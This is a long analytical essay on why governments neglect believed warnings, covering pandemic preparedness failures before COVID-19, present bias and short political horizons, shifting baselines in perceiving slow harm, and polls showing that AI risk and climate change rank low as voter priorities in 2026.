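The International Health Regulations, revised in 2005, require countries to be able to detect, report and respond to dangerous outbreaks. After the 2009 swine flu pandemic, WHO asked a committee to review how well the regulations had worked. In *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the committee concluded that the world was "ill-prepared to respond to a severe influenza pandemic" or any similar emergency. CTV News' *World not prepared for health emergency* reported that the committee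 also found countries were implementing the regulations too slowly. The committee asked for a $100 million emergency fund and a reserve of health workers, but governments had created neither when Ebola broke out in West Africa.

Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2013 and 2016. Four panels then reviewed WHO's performance, and *The Ebola Outbreak* compares their proposals for reforming the agency. One panel, the Commission on a Global Health Risk Framework for the Future, proposed spending $4.5 billion a year on preparedness. It estimated that pandemics would cost the world more than $60 billion a year on average. By the cost-loss rule, the spending would be worthwhile if it prevented more than about 7.5 percent of that loss.

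Three months before the first known cases in Wuhan, *A World at Risk* (2019) warned that a fast-moving airborne pandemic could kill up to 80 million people. The report came from the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a group of experts brought together by WHO and the World Bank. In the part of the foreword reprinted in Altinget's *World at risk of pandemics, warns global monitoring board*, the co-chairs complained that governments had carried out many earlier recommendations poorly or not at all. They blamed "a cycle of panic and neglect".

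Governments accepted the basic warning. From 2005 until COVID-19 arrived, British officials consistently ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most serious civil emergency risk. In January 2019, American intelligence agencies told Congress that the United States remained vulnerable to the next flu pandemic or other large outbreak.

### What the exercises found

In October 2016 more than 950 British officials and health workers took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a flu pandemic. The scenario began in the seventh week of the pandemic, with a vaccine on order but not yet available. Up to half the population would fall ill, and between 200,000 and 400,000 people would die.

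Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the official report on the exercise, concluded that Britain's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Some plans referred to organisations that no longer existed. Others were never written down and depended on staff who remembered the 2009 pandemic, many of whom were leaving. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that care providers could cope.

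The report listed 22 lessons, and a board of officials was supposed to deal with them by 2018. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, states that 14 of the 22 were still incomplete in June 2020. The board had drafted emergency legislation and done some work on managing large numbers of deaths, but it had not finished planning how hospitals and social care would handle a surge of patients. *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care* (Marsden, 2026) reports that social care was still an "afterthought" when the pandemic began.

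Many witnesses blamed Operation Yellowhammer, the government's preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. In January 2019 the Cabinet Office team responsible for emergencies paused all but a few essential activities to work on it. Oliver Dowden, a minister at the time, argued that Yellowhammer had also made the government "match fit" for COVID-19, because it had recruited about 15,000 extra staff who could move to other work. Hallett accepted that Yellowhammer had improved medicine stocks and knowledge of supply chains, but found that the board would have missed its deadline anyway.

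The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals in August 2019. It simulated a new bird flu that started in China and, according to HuffPost, was expected to make 110 million Americans ill. The US health department (HHS) wrote in its *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) that it was supposed to lead the response but had no mechanism for giving tasks to other departments, and that it would need more than $10 billion in new money immediately. It also reported that the country lacked the factories or raw materials to make enough masks, needles, vaccines and medicines, and that other countries would be competing for the same imports.

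HuffPost, citing *The New York Times*, reports that the Trump administration did little about these lessons. That is only weak evidence of neglect, because the covering letter to the final report is dated 9 December 2019, and nobody could have built a mask industry in the few weeks that remained. The United States had also handed out about 85 million N95 masks, which filter out fine particles, from its national stockpile during the 2009 pandemic. It never replaced most of them, which is stronger evidence of neglect.

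### Planning for the wrong disease

Hallett found that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Its planners used two worst-case scenarios for infectious disease. In 2019, these were a flu pandemic that would kill 820,000 people and an outbreak of any other new disease that would kill 200. COVID-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in Britain by June 2023, over a thousand times as many as in the second scenario.

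The health department had based the lower figure on SARS, a coronavirus that caused 774 known deaths worldwide in 2002 and 2003. Its expert advisers had said a similar outbreak was likely but that they could not estimate its impact. Planners nevertheless treated 200 deaths as the worst case, so they designed testing and contact tracing for a few hundred patients at most. Their risk assessments repeatedly cited a national SARS plan. The Inquiry asked for the plan, never received one, and was not satisfied that it ever existed.

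The planners had a partial defence. Experts across the Western world ranked flu as the greatest danger, and Hallett agrees that it still is. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergencies team, told the Inquiry that her staff lacked the capacity to plan for many different pandemics. But SARS and MERS, a deadlier coronavirus first identified in 2012, had already shown that coronaviruses could cause serious outbreaks, and Hallett concluded that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable.

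Public Health England (2016) reported on Exercise Alice, which simulated a large outbreak of MERS in England. The health department had commissioned it because the Chief Medical Officer was worried about the country's readiness. Hallett found that the outbreaks and exercises of those years had revealed the need for a system of mass quarantine, but nobody acted on it. The department had started to study how East Asian countries quarantined people, then put the project on hold in what it called a "workload prioritisation exercise".

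Implementing all 22 Cygnus lessons would have helped care homes and hospitals but would probably have done little to contain the virus. The UK government's *Annex A* acknowledges that Cygnus was not designed to consider other pandemics or ways to prevent widespread transmission. The scenario began in week seven of the outbreak, so participants never had to consider whether they could have stopped it in the first week.

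### The countries that scored highest

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on readiness for epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100 and Britain second with 77.9. The average was 40.2, and the researchers stressed that no country was fully prepared.

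By the end of 2021, the United States had reported about 2,500 COVID-19 deaths per million people and Britain about 2,200. New Zealand, which ranked 35th, had reported about ten. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* in 2022 and found no meaningful link between the index and rates of infection or death. Researchers have offered several explanations:

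- **Trust.** The same group found fewer infections in countries where people trusted the government and each other. They estimated that the world would have had about 40 percent fewer infections if trust between people everywhere had matched the level in the top quarter of countries. This is only a correlation, and trusting countries also tend to be less corrupt and less unequal.
- **Leadership.** The index measured what a country could do, but leaders still had to use it. This is plausible for the United States, where the president and many state governors disagreed openly about masks and closures. It is also hard to test, because people can blame bad leadership for any bad result.
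- **Age.** COVID-19 killed old people at a far higher rate, and the countries with high scores tend to have older populations. Age explained nearly half of the variation in how deadly an infection was. But the *Lancet* comparison had already adjusted for age and still found no link.
- **Undercounting.** Many countries with low scores failed to record most of their deaths. India reported about 480,000 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, while WHO estimated that 4.7 million more people had died than in normal years.

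In 2023, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for age and undercounted deaths, and found that countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index had fewer excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States still did much worse than its score implied. Several of the researchers had worked on the index. For countries with poor death records, estimates of excess deaths come from statistical models, which often use national characteristics related to wealth. Rich countries score higher on the index, so the models may have produced part of the link between scores and deaths.

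The index probably did measure useful things such as laboratories and vaccine research, in which the United States and Britain were strong. But it was based on published information, including laws and plans, which would not easily reveal a stockpile full of expired masks. A high ranking can also make a government complacent. Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary, had been told that the country's preparations were among the best in the world, and he did not learn the detailed condition of the stockpile until he asked in February 2020.

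### How capacity decays

Most protective equipment stockpiled under a pandemic plan lasts only about five years, so a government that wants to keep 100 million usable masks has to replace about 20 million every year, even if nobody needs them. It can avoid some of the waste by passing older stock to hospitals before it expires.

Britain set up its stockpile after the 2009 pandemic, and officials did not replace enough of it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 Report* describes what was left in England:

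| Item | State of the stockpile |
|---|---|
| Aprons | 21.9% of the target in October 2019, 75% in February 2020 |
| Gloves | 24.4% of the target in October 2019, 69% in February 2020 |
| Masks | 3.8 million in January 2020, of which officials expected 34% to be usable |
| Gowns | None until February 2020 |

Wales had no high-protection masks that were still in date. Even a full stockpile would have been too small, because planners had intended it to supply only hospitals for 15 weeks. Care homes were expected to buy their own. In March 2020 the Cabinet Office calculated that England would run out of aprons and some masks in less than two weeks.

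Officials had arranged "just-in-time" contracts for suppliers to deliver more equipment when a pandemic began. This was cheaper than storing the equipment, and officials checked every six months that the suppliers could deliver. But the contracts failed when every country tried to buy the same products, mostly from China. The government then bought in a panic. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 'In Brief' summary* (2026), almost £10 billion of the roughly £15 billion that Britain spent on protective equipment was wasted. A better stockpile would have given buyers more time, though it would not have prevented all of that waste.

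Skills and staffing also decline over time. In November 2019, an internal email described Northern Ireland's emergency planning branch as "not fit for purpose" after years without investment. In the United States, the main federal grant for state and local health emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2019, even before adjusting for inflation.

Funding usually returns only after the next outbreak has begun. Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak, a cascade of warnings went unheeded* reports that Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency funding for Ebola. Some of it went to the agency that later ran Crimson Contagion. But emergency money runs out, and laboratories need staff every year. Voters also reward relief after a disaster more than prevention.

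Some gains survive the cycle. WHO finally got its emergency fund in 2015, and the Ebola epidemic led governments and foundations to create CEPI, a coalition that pays for vaccines against epidemic diseases. Before 2020, CEPI was funding research on MERS vaccines, including work at Oxford University that helped scientists there develop a COVID-19 vaccine within a year.

### Preparedness in late 2026

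WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Under its most important provision, participating manufacturers will give WHO rapid access to 20 percent of the vaccines, tests and medicines they make during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. In return, they would get quick access to samples and genetic data from dangerous viruses.

Countries left the details to an annex, which negotiators were supposed to finish by May 2026 but still have not. Poorer countries want firm guarantees of a share before they hand over samples, while richer countries with large drug industries want more flexibility for companies. The agreement does not yet bind any country, because none can sign it until members adopt the annex, and 60 must then ratify it.

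The World Bank and WHO estimated in 2022 that pandemic preparedness needed an extra $10.5 billion a year in international funding. Governments created the Pandemic Fund that year to help close the gap, and it had raised about $3 billion in total by the end of 2024. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled nearly $500 million of projects on mRNA vaccines, the technology behind two of the fastest-developed COVID-19 vaccines. The United States, which had provided roughly a sixth of WHO's income, left the organisation in January 2026, and WHO's members cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion.

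Britain has done more, holding a large pandemic exercise called Pegasus in autumn 2025 and publishing a new preparedness strategy in March 2026. In July, the Inquiry concluded that the government had started to make progress but still had more to do. The strategy's success will depend on whether officials are still replacing expired masks in the 2030s.

### How specific a warning needs to be

An accurate warning that some pandemic will come one day is too vague to help a health minister decide what to buy. Naming the disease makes planning easier, but it can also lead governments to prepare too narrowly. Before Covid-19, Britain had spent more than £400 million on Tamiflu, a flu drug that doesn't work against coronaviruses.

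The most useful warnings specify what a country will run short of. Crimson Contagion was about flu, but its findings on masks, needles, money and authority applied almost unchanged to COVID-19. Identifying likely shortages also partly answers Hammond's objection, because planners don't need a separate plan for every virus if many viruses require the same equipment and staff.

Planning for one disease at a time can make shared equipment look like a waste of money. Suppose a reserve of masks costs $3 million over a decade and would prevent $20 million of losses in either a flu or a coronavirus pandemic, each of which has a 10 percent chance of happening in that decade. The expected benefit for either disease alone is $2 million, which is less than the masks cost. For both diseases together it is $4 million, which is enough to justify buying them.

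Even specific advice may not produce quick action. In June 2019 the British government's advisers on respiratory viruses recommended buying 20 million gowns. The board that oversaw the stockpile discussed the recommendation in October, and buying began in February 2020. The health department's most senior official told the Inquiry that this speed was not unusual.

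## Short institutional time horizons and slowly accumulating harm

Delays like the one over gowns can happen even when an institution believes the warning, accepts the advice and intends to act on it, but puts off the work again every year.

### Why sincere plans slip

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives an everyday example. On 1 February, almost everyone would rather do seven hours of an unpleasant job on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April. But when 1 April arrives, most people put the job off and accept the extra hour, because the unpleasantness is now immediate.

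Economists usually describe this present bias with two numbers, δ and β. Ordinary discounting multiplies a payoff t years away by δ^t, where δ is slightly below 1. Present bias also multiplies every future payoff by β, so the payoff counts for β × δ^t, while an immediate payoff counts in full. Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, credits the formula to Phelps and Pollak (1968) and Laibson (1997).

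Suppose acting on a warning costs 100 and prevents a loss of 180 ten years later, with δ at 0.97 and β at 0.7. The table shows how the choice looks today.

| Choice | Cost | Benefit | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now, without present bias | 100 | 133 | 33 |
| Act next year, without present bias | 97 | 129 | 32 |
| Act now, with present bias | 100 | 93 | −7 |
| Act next year, with present bias | 68 | 90 | 22 |

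With present bias, acting now looks like a small loss and acting next year looks like a good investment, because β shrinks next year's cost as well as the benefit. The decision-maker therefore sincerely plans to act next year. A year later the cost is immediate again, the net gain is back to −7, and the decision-maker postpones for another year. Waiting can sometimes be useful because it brings new information, but in this example it brings none.

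A β of 0.7 is fairly strong present bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, which combined 86 studies, puts β at about 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards. But even a β of 0.94 can cause delay. Acting now then seems to yield a gain of about 25 and acting next year about 30, so anyone who expects to follow through next year will still wait. In this example, any β below 0.99 leads to delay. Measured without present bias, waiting a year reduces the gain by only about 1, which makes each postponement easy to excuse.

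O'Donoghue and Rabin call people naive if they don't foresee their own present bias, and sophisticated if they do. When the burden of acting comes before the benefit, even a tiny bias can do naive people great harm, because they keep believing that they will act tomorrow. A sophisticated person with a small bias loses little. But foresight isn't enough when β is 0.7, meaning that anything in the future counts for only 70 percent as much as it would today. Acting now then looks like a loss even to someone who expects to postpone forever, though that person would gain by making a binding commitment today to act next year.

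### Groups and present bias

These estimates of β come from individuals, but a ministry is a group, and a group can show present bias even if none of its members do. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, imagine two people who share everything and choose whatever gives them the most total satisfaction. For each day of delay, Constantine multiplies the value of future satisfaction by 0.5 and Patience by 0.8, and both are consistent over time.

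Constantine and Patience can have 10 units of satisfaction each today or 15 each tomorrow. Each day of delay multiplies the value of satisfaction by 0.5 for Constantine and 0.8 for Patience. Today's option is worth a total of 20 to them, and tomorrow's is worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10 now. If both options are a day further away, the totals are 13 and 13.35, and they prefer to wait for the 15. Constantine cares less about the choice the more distant it is, so Patience's preference decides it. When the day arrives, his impatience counts in full again and they take the 10.

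Jackson and Yariv prove that this problem is hard to avoid. If a group's members discount the future at different rates, any rule that gives more than one of them a say and respects unanimous preferences will produce inconsistent choices over time. In their laboratory experiments, three-quarters of the people choosing for a group showed present bias, and fewer than 2 percent were consistent. IGC's *Fickle groups* provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. When 425 community health workers in Pakistan divided up tasks over three weeks, groups showed more present bias than individuals did.

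### What voters reward

A short time horizon can delay action even without present bias. Suppose elections come every four years and a minister has an even chance of surviving each one. The minister then has a 25 percent chance of surviving the two elections before the benefit in the example arrives. If ministers get credit only for what happens while they hold office, a benefit worth 133 to society is worth about 33 to the minister, who must spend 100 now.

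Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with the results of five US presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, in about 3,100 counties. Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.8 percentage points. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency training, produced no measurable gain.

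The government spent accordingly, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage in the next four-year election cycle and about $15 in total. The four-year figure could be anywhere from $1.60 to $13, by a rough calculation from their standard errors, but even the low end is more than the dollar spent. These estimates are averages for past projects, and the next project might achieve less.

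The study's own tests are evidence against simple short-sightedness, although its title calls voters myopic. Voters rewarded relief about equally whether it came in the year before an election or over the previous three years. They also gave no credit for preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Who received the money mattered more. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending went to individuals, so voters may have preferred direct payments over spending on public goods, whatever the timing.

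Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a later study, which found that opponents of such spending often lacked information about its advantages over relief. Lack of personal experience of disasters did not explain their opposition. People can accept a flood warning without knowing that building a levee costs less than rescuing people after a flood.

### Distrust of distant promises

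Elected governments sometimes pay now for benefits that come decades later. In *Governing for the Long Term*, Jacobs (2011) studies the history of public pensions in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States and identifies three obstacles to such investments. Politicians fear that voters will notice the cost and punish them, nobody can predict the distant benefits reliably, and organised interests would rather shift the cost to someone else.

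Canada overcame these obstacles in its 1998 pension reform. Actuaries had warned that the fund would run out by 2015. The federal and provincial governments agreed to raise contributions from about 6 percent of covered earnings to 9.9 percent by 2003, and to have an independent board invest the surplus. The fund held more than 700 billion Canadian dollars by 2025. In the United States, Congress waited until 1983, when Social Security was months from being unable to pay full benefits. It then raised the retirement age from 65 to 67, but so gradually that it first affected new retirees in the 2000s. Voters accepted a distant cost more easily than an immediate one, as present bias would predict.

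Jacobs and a colleague ran an experiment to find out what ordinary citizens thought, since these cases don't show it. They described a reform that would impose costs now to protect a public programme from a crisis either five or 40 years away. Good Authority, a political science website, reports that support was nearly 20 percent higher when the benefits were five years away. The main reason was that people doubted they would ever see the more distant benefits. Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why do citizens discount the future?*, conclude that much of the public's bias towards the present comes from uncertainty about the long term.

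Jacobs and Matthews (2017), in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*, argue that support for public investment depends on the institutions that will carry it out. If they are right, people may care about the future and still oppose paying for it because they expect a later government to spend the money on something else. That expectation is often reasonable. In Canada, an independent board made it harder for politicians to divert money from the pension fund, and most provinces must agree before anyone changes the plan.

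Voters may also be more patient than politicians assume. *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?* reports a survey experiment on policies whose rewards could take several electoral cycles to arrive, in which respondents only slightly preferred earlier rewards. But respondents give up nothing by supporting a policy in a survey, whereas Healy and Malhotra's evidence comes from real votes.

### The tragedy of the horizon

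Central bankers don't have to win elections, but their legal mandates also limit how far ahead they look. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, described the problem to insurers at Lloyd's of London in a September 2015 speech, *Breaking the Tragedy of the Horizon*. He argued that the worst effects of climate change would come after the business cycle, the political cycle and the planning period of central banks, so the present generation had no direct incentive to prevent them. He put the horizon for setting interest rates at two to three years, and for financial stability at about a decade. By the time climate change became a defining issue for financial stability, he said, "it may already be too late".

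The insurers in his audience also had a short horizon, because property policies typically last a year. Carney thought this left them well placed to cope with more storms in the near term. They can raise the price or withdraw at the next renewal, but a homeowner with a 25-year mortgage can't adjust so easily. Carney described places in the Caribbean where storms had left households unable to get private cover, after which mortgage lending dried up and people abandoned whole neighbourhoods.

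Carney promoted better corporate disclosure of climate risks. In a 2019 speech published by the BIS, he said that financial firms managing almost $110 trillion supported the new reporting standard. In 2021 the Bank of England tested how banks and insurers would fare over 30 years of climate change, far longer than its usual tests cover. But it did not use the results to set banks' capital requirements. Disclosure and long-range tests can inform people with short horizons, but they don't give them a reason to act.

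### Why slow harm escapes notice

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how his colleagues could overlook the collapse of fish stocks. Each generation of scientists treated the stocks at the start of its career as normal and measured decline from there, a pattern researchers now call a shifting baseline. If stocks fell by 20 percent in every generation, each generation of scientists would see a moderate problem, but two-thirds of the fish would be gone after five.

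People's baseline for normal weather can shift within a few years. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted how often people in each county mentioned the weather, then compared counties whose recent temperatures had moved by different amounts from their 1980s averages. People commented more when the temperature was unusual for the place and season, but after about five years of similar temperatures they no longer treated them as remarkable. They seemed to base their idea of normal weather on the period between two and eight years earlier.

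The researchers also found that extreme temperatures still made posts that didn't mention the weather more negative after five to ten years of exposure. This suggests that people had changed their expectations without adapting successfully.

A moving baseline can hide almost any amount of gradual warming. If the climate warms by 0.2°C per decade and people compare today with five years ago, they will notice a change of only about 0.1°C, even after 50 years, when the total has reached 1°C. Moore and colleagues applied their own estimates to a scenario of very high emissions and found that Americans would experience about a quarter of years across the century as cooler than they expected.

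The study measured what people wrote about, which is only indirect evidence of what they believe or how they vote. It also covered only average temperatures, and people may get used to fires and floods less easily. Still, the finding helps explain why people who accept climate science might feel no particular need to act this year.

A gradual trend can be more noticeable when people see it as a series of yes-or-no events. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) told participants about a fictional town with cold winters. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The others saw whether the local lake had frozen each winter, based on data the researchers had generated to show an equally strong trend. Participants then rated how much climate change had affected the town, from 1 to 10. The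 lake group averaged 7.5 and the temperature group 6.6. With records from five real lakes, the averages were 7.8 for the lake group and 6.7 for the temperature group.

In another experiment, 73 percent of those who saw the lake graph thought there had been a pronounced break from the usual pattern, compared with 56 percent of those who saw temperatures, though neither graph contained one. Liu and colleagues suggest that people attribute gradual warming to normal temperature swings. A lake that usually froze and now usually doesn't seems to have changed suddenly. Some of the effect may arise simply because a lost skating season is easier to picture than a warmer average. When the researchers replaced "froze" with a neutral label, the wording made a difference only where the trend was unclear.

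This is a slightly awkward tool for an honest warning because it works partly by creating a false impression. Liu and colleagues recommend showing both kinds of graph together. They measured opinions after a task that took about two minutes, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts or leads anyone to act.

### Reform after disaster

Slow harm lacks the sudden change that prompts people to act, but a disaster can provide it. In January 2005, California's water department published a warning about the state's flood defences, and experts described the Central Valley's levees as a "ticking time bomb". Large-scale work began only after Hurricane Katrina that August. In November 2006, 64 percent of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood protection. Support reached 67 percent in Los Angeles County, although most of the money would go elsewhere.

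Most disasters don't prompt governments to prepare better. Healy and Malhotra found that damage in a county led to more relief there but no significant increase in preparedness. A disaster can even divert money from preventing the next one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government gave priority to terrorism. Federal spending on preparedness for natural disasters, excluding grants to fire departments, fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election, and Hurricane Katrina struck the following summer.

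Attention also fades before the work is finished. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps among the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern. The two polls asked different questions, but the difference in wording can't easily explain so large a drop. The same thing had happened after Hurricane Betsy in 1965, as the completion date for the levee project that followed slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008.

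The Dutch sustained their response to the 1953 flood for much longer. The government appointed a commission within three weeks, Parliament passed the Delta Act in 1958, and engineers completed the last great storm barrier in 1997. Dutch law now sets a maximum acceptable probability of flooding for each stretch of dike and requires regular inspections. If a stretch fails, its managers must strengthen it, and a dedicated national fund helps pay for the work. Like the lake graph, the test turns gradual decay into a yes-or-no result, but here a failure creates a legal duty to act. The Dutch also have an unusually strong reason to persist, because more than half of their country is prone to flooding.

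Waiting for a disaster before acting is a poor strategy when the harm can't be reversed. Rebuilding a levee protects a city from the next storm, but greenhouse gases already in the air will keep warming the planet after voters become alarmed.

### Institutions for future generations

Some countries have created officials or committees to speak for people who can't yet vote. A 2015 Welsh law requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and a Future Generations Commissioner checks how well they do it. The commissioner can review a public body and make recommendations. The body must follow them or publish its reasons for refusing, but the commissioner can't block a decision.

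The best-known test was a planned motorway near Newport that would have cost about £1.4 billion. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed it, and the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it in 2019. He cited its cost and environmental damage, so he might have cancelled it without her opposition. The courts have given the law little force, and one High Court judge described its central duty as deliberately vague and aspirational.

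Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993, during a severe recession, and made it permanent in 2000. Each government must submit a report on the long-term future, and the committee's 17 members respond to it. This requires ministers and legislators to discuss distant risks at least once per term. But the committee rarely handles bills and has no control over the budget, so its influence on spending is hard to find.

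Bodies with stronger powers have had trouble surviving. In 2001 Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations who could demand information and time to comment on bills, which gave him some power to delay them. Legislators let the post lapse when his term ended in 2006. Hungary also created a separate ombudsman for future generations in 2008, but in 2012 it reduced the post to a deputy's role with weaker powers. Two cases can't establish a rule, but legislators have an obvious motive to remove an official who makes short-term decisions harder.

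A less ambitious Finnish institution, the National Emergency Supply Agency, may have done more to prepare for a specific harm. It stores fuel, grain, medicines and medical equipment, and a small levy on energy pays for it, so its money doesn't depend on annual budget negotiations. When COVID-19 arrived, Finland had a reserve of masks while many other countries were competing to buy them. Some of the masks were years old, and the agency then wasted millions of euros on unsuitable replacements from China, but the levy had maintained a stockpile through decades when hardly anyone needed it.

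## Believing in a risk without giving it priority

Finland's levy pays for emergency reserves even when no one is thinking about them. Most preparation for distant harms has to compete for money and attention every year, and it can lose to other priorities even when nearly everyone believes the risk is real. Opinion polls give some idea of how often that happens.

### Belief, worry and priority

Pollsters measure belief in a risk by asking whether it is real or likely, worry by asking how concerned people are, and priority by asking how it compares with other issues. A person can believe in climate change, worry about it and still vote based on food prices without contradicting themselves.

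Pollsters also ask about priorities in several ways. Every month the polling company Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. In a rating question, respondents instead rate each issue on a list separately. When Gallup (2024) did this before the 2024 presidential election, 90 percent of registered voters called the economy extremely or very important, 85 percent said the same of democracy and 83 percent of terrorism and national security. Respondents could call every issue important, which a forced-choice question prevents by limiting how many they can pick. Echelon Insights (2026), another polling firm, had voters pick the biggest issue facing the country from a list of 16, and then the second biggest.

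The table compares Americans' answers about AI in 2026. The belief figure comes from a *Politico* poll described in Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The worry figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports the October ranking by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago.

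| What people said | Poll | AI | Cost of living |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September | 73% | – |
| At least a moderate risk that it destroys humanity | Politico, September | 63% | – |
| Among the most important issues for their vote | AP-NORC, October | 35% | 84% |
| Biggest or second-biggest issue | Echelon, June | 4% | 46% |
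| Single biggest issue | Echelon, June | 1% | 29% |
| Most important problem, in their own words | Gallup, September | 1% | 13% |

Seventy-three percent of Americans are concerned about AI, but only 1 percent think it matters most, so a campaigner and an opponent could each cite an accurate figure. The 1 percent comes from Gallup's nearest category, the advancement of computers and technology, so it may include complaints about things other than AI.

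The cost of living comes far ahead of AI in every format. Napolitan News Service (2026), which uses both lists and open questions, also finds that economic issues consistently come first. But the size of the lead depends on the format, from a little over two to one in the AP-NORC poll to more than eleven to one in Echelon's. Someone who considers AI the fourth most important issue can count towards the 35 percent but not the 4 percent. The polls also used different samples, and part of the difference may be a real change of opinion, since several AI researchers issued alarming public warnings between June and October.

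Another weakness of lists is that people can only choose what is on them. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), an opinion piece, notes that AI was missing from the 16 topics in Gallup's March 2026 survey of national worries, and treats this as a sign that Americans don't care much about it. But the omission mainly reflects Gallup's choice of topics. The open-ended question is better evidence, because respondents were free to answer "AI" and almost none did.

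### Climate change

Surveys by Yale and George Mason universities have found for several years that about 70 percent of Americans think global warming is happening, and nearly two-thirds are at least somewhat worried about it. Yet in Echelon's poll, only 1 percent called the environment and climate change the country's biggest issue, and 6 percent put it in their top two. Puck (2026), a news outlet, reported the same 6 percent for a similar question in July. When Gallup asked an open-ended question, 1 percent or less named the environment each month from March to September 2026.

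Climate change does better when polls ask people to rate the importance of each issue, but it still ranks near the bottom. In 2018, Gallup found that roughly half of voters considered it important, placing it among the two lowest issues on the list. In 2022, 26 percent called it extremely important to their vote, the lowest figure for any issue Gallup tested, according to The Center Square.

Americans might be unusual. The best evidence about the rest of the world comes from *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, which Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk published in 2024. They added questions to Gallup's world survey in 2021 and 2022, and almost 130,000 people answered them in 125 countries that together produce about 96 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Interviewers asked whether people would give 1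 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Sixty-nine percent said yes, and another 6 percent said they would give a smaller amount. Eighty-nine percent wanted their government to do more.

The economists also asked people to guess how many of their fellow citizens would give the 1 percent. The average guess was 43 percent, 26 percentage points too low, and people underestimated the share in all 125 countries.

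The 69 percent is less impressive because nobody in the survey had to pay and the question mentioned only one cause. If interviewers had also asked for 1 percent for each of 19 other causes, such as pandemics, antibiotics and flood defences, a person who kept saying yes would have promised a fifth of the household's income. So the survey measures support for action on climate change much better than it measures how much priority people give it.

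Voters in Washington, a fairly liberal American state, rejected carbon taxes in 2016 and 2018. But in 2024, about 62 percent voted to keep a carbon market that the state had already set up.

### Is there a limited pool of worry?

The psychologist Elke Weber and others have suggested that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that worrying more about one danger makes them worry less about others. Answers to Gallup's open question about the most important problem facing the United States seem to support this. On 7 September 2001, 39 percent of Americans named an economic problem. A month later, after the terrorist attacks, only 20 percent did, although the economy was in recession. By February 2002 the figure was back to 40 percent.

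In February 2009, with unemployment at about 8 percent, 86 percent of Americans named an economic issue as the country's most important problem. In July 2020, unemployment was above 10 percent, but only 9 percent named one, at a time when COVID-19 and racial injustice dominated the news.

But these figures measure attention, and people can stop mentioning a danger without worrying about it any less. Gallup also limits the answers by asking for the most important problem. Americans named about 1.3 problems each in every month from March to September 2026, regardless of the news.

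Darrick Evensen and colleagues tested worry more directly in a 2021 study. They surveyed 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found that concern about climate change had not fallen during the pandemic. Survey ratings also suggest that people can worry more about one issue without worrying less about another. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did in Gallup's October 2026 survey, which would be unlikely if everyone had the same fixed amount of worry. The evidence fits a limited pool of attention better than a limited pool of worry, and a risk needs attention to become a priority.

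### Do people lose interest?

The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in his 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology*. At first, experts know about a problem but the public ignores it. Then a dramatic event alarms people and makes them eager to solve the problem quickly. They gradually realise what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Some get discouraged, others get bored, and public attention moves to a newer problem.

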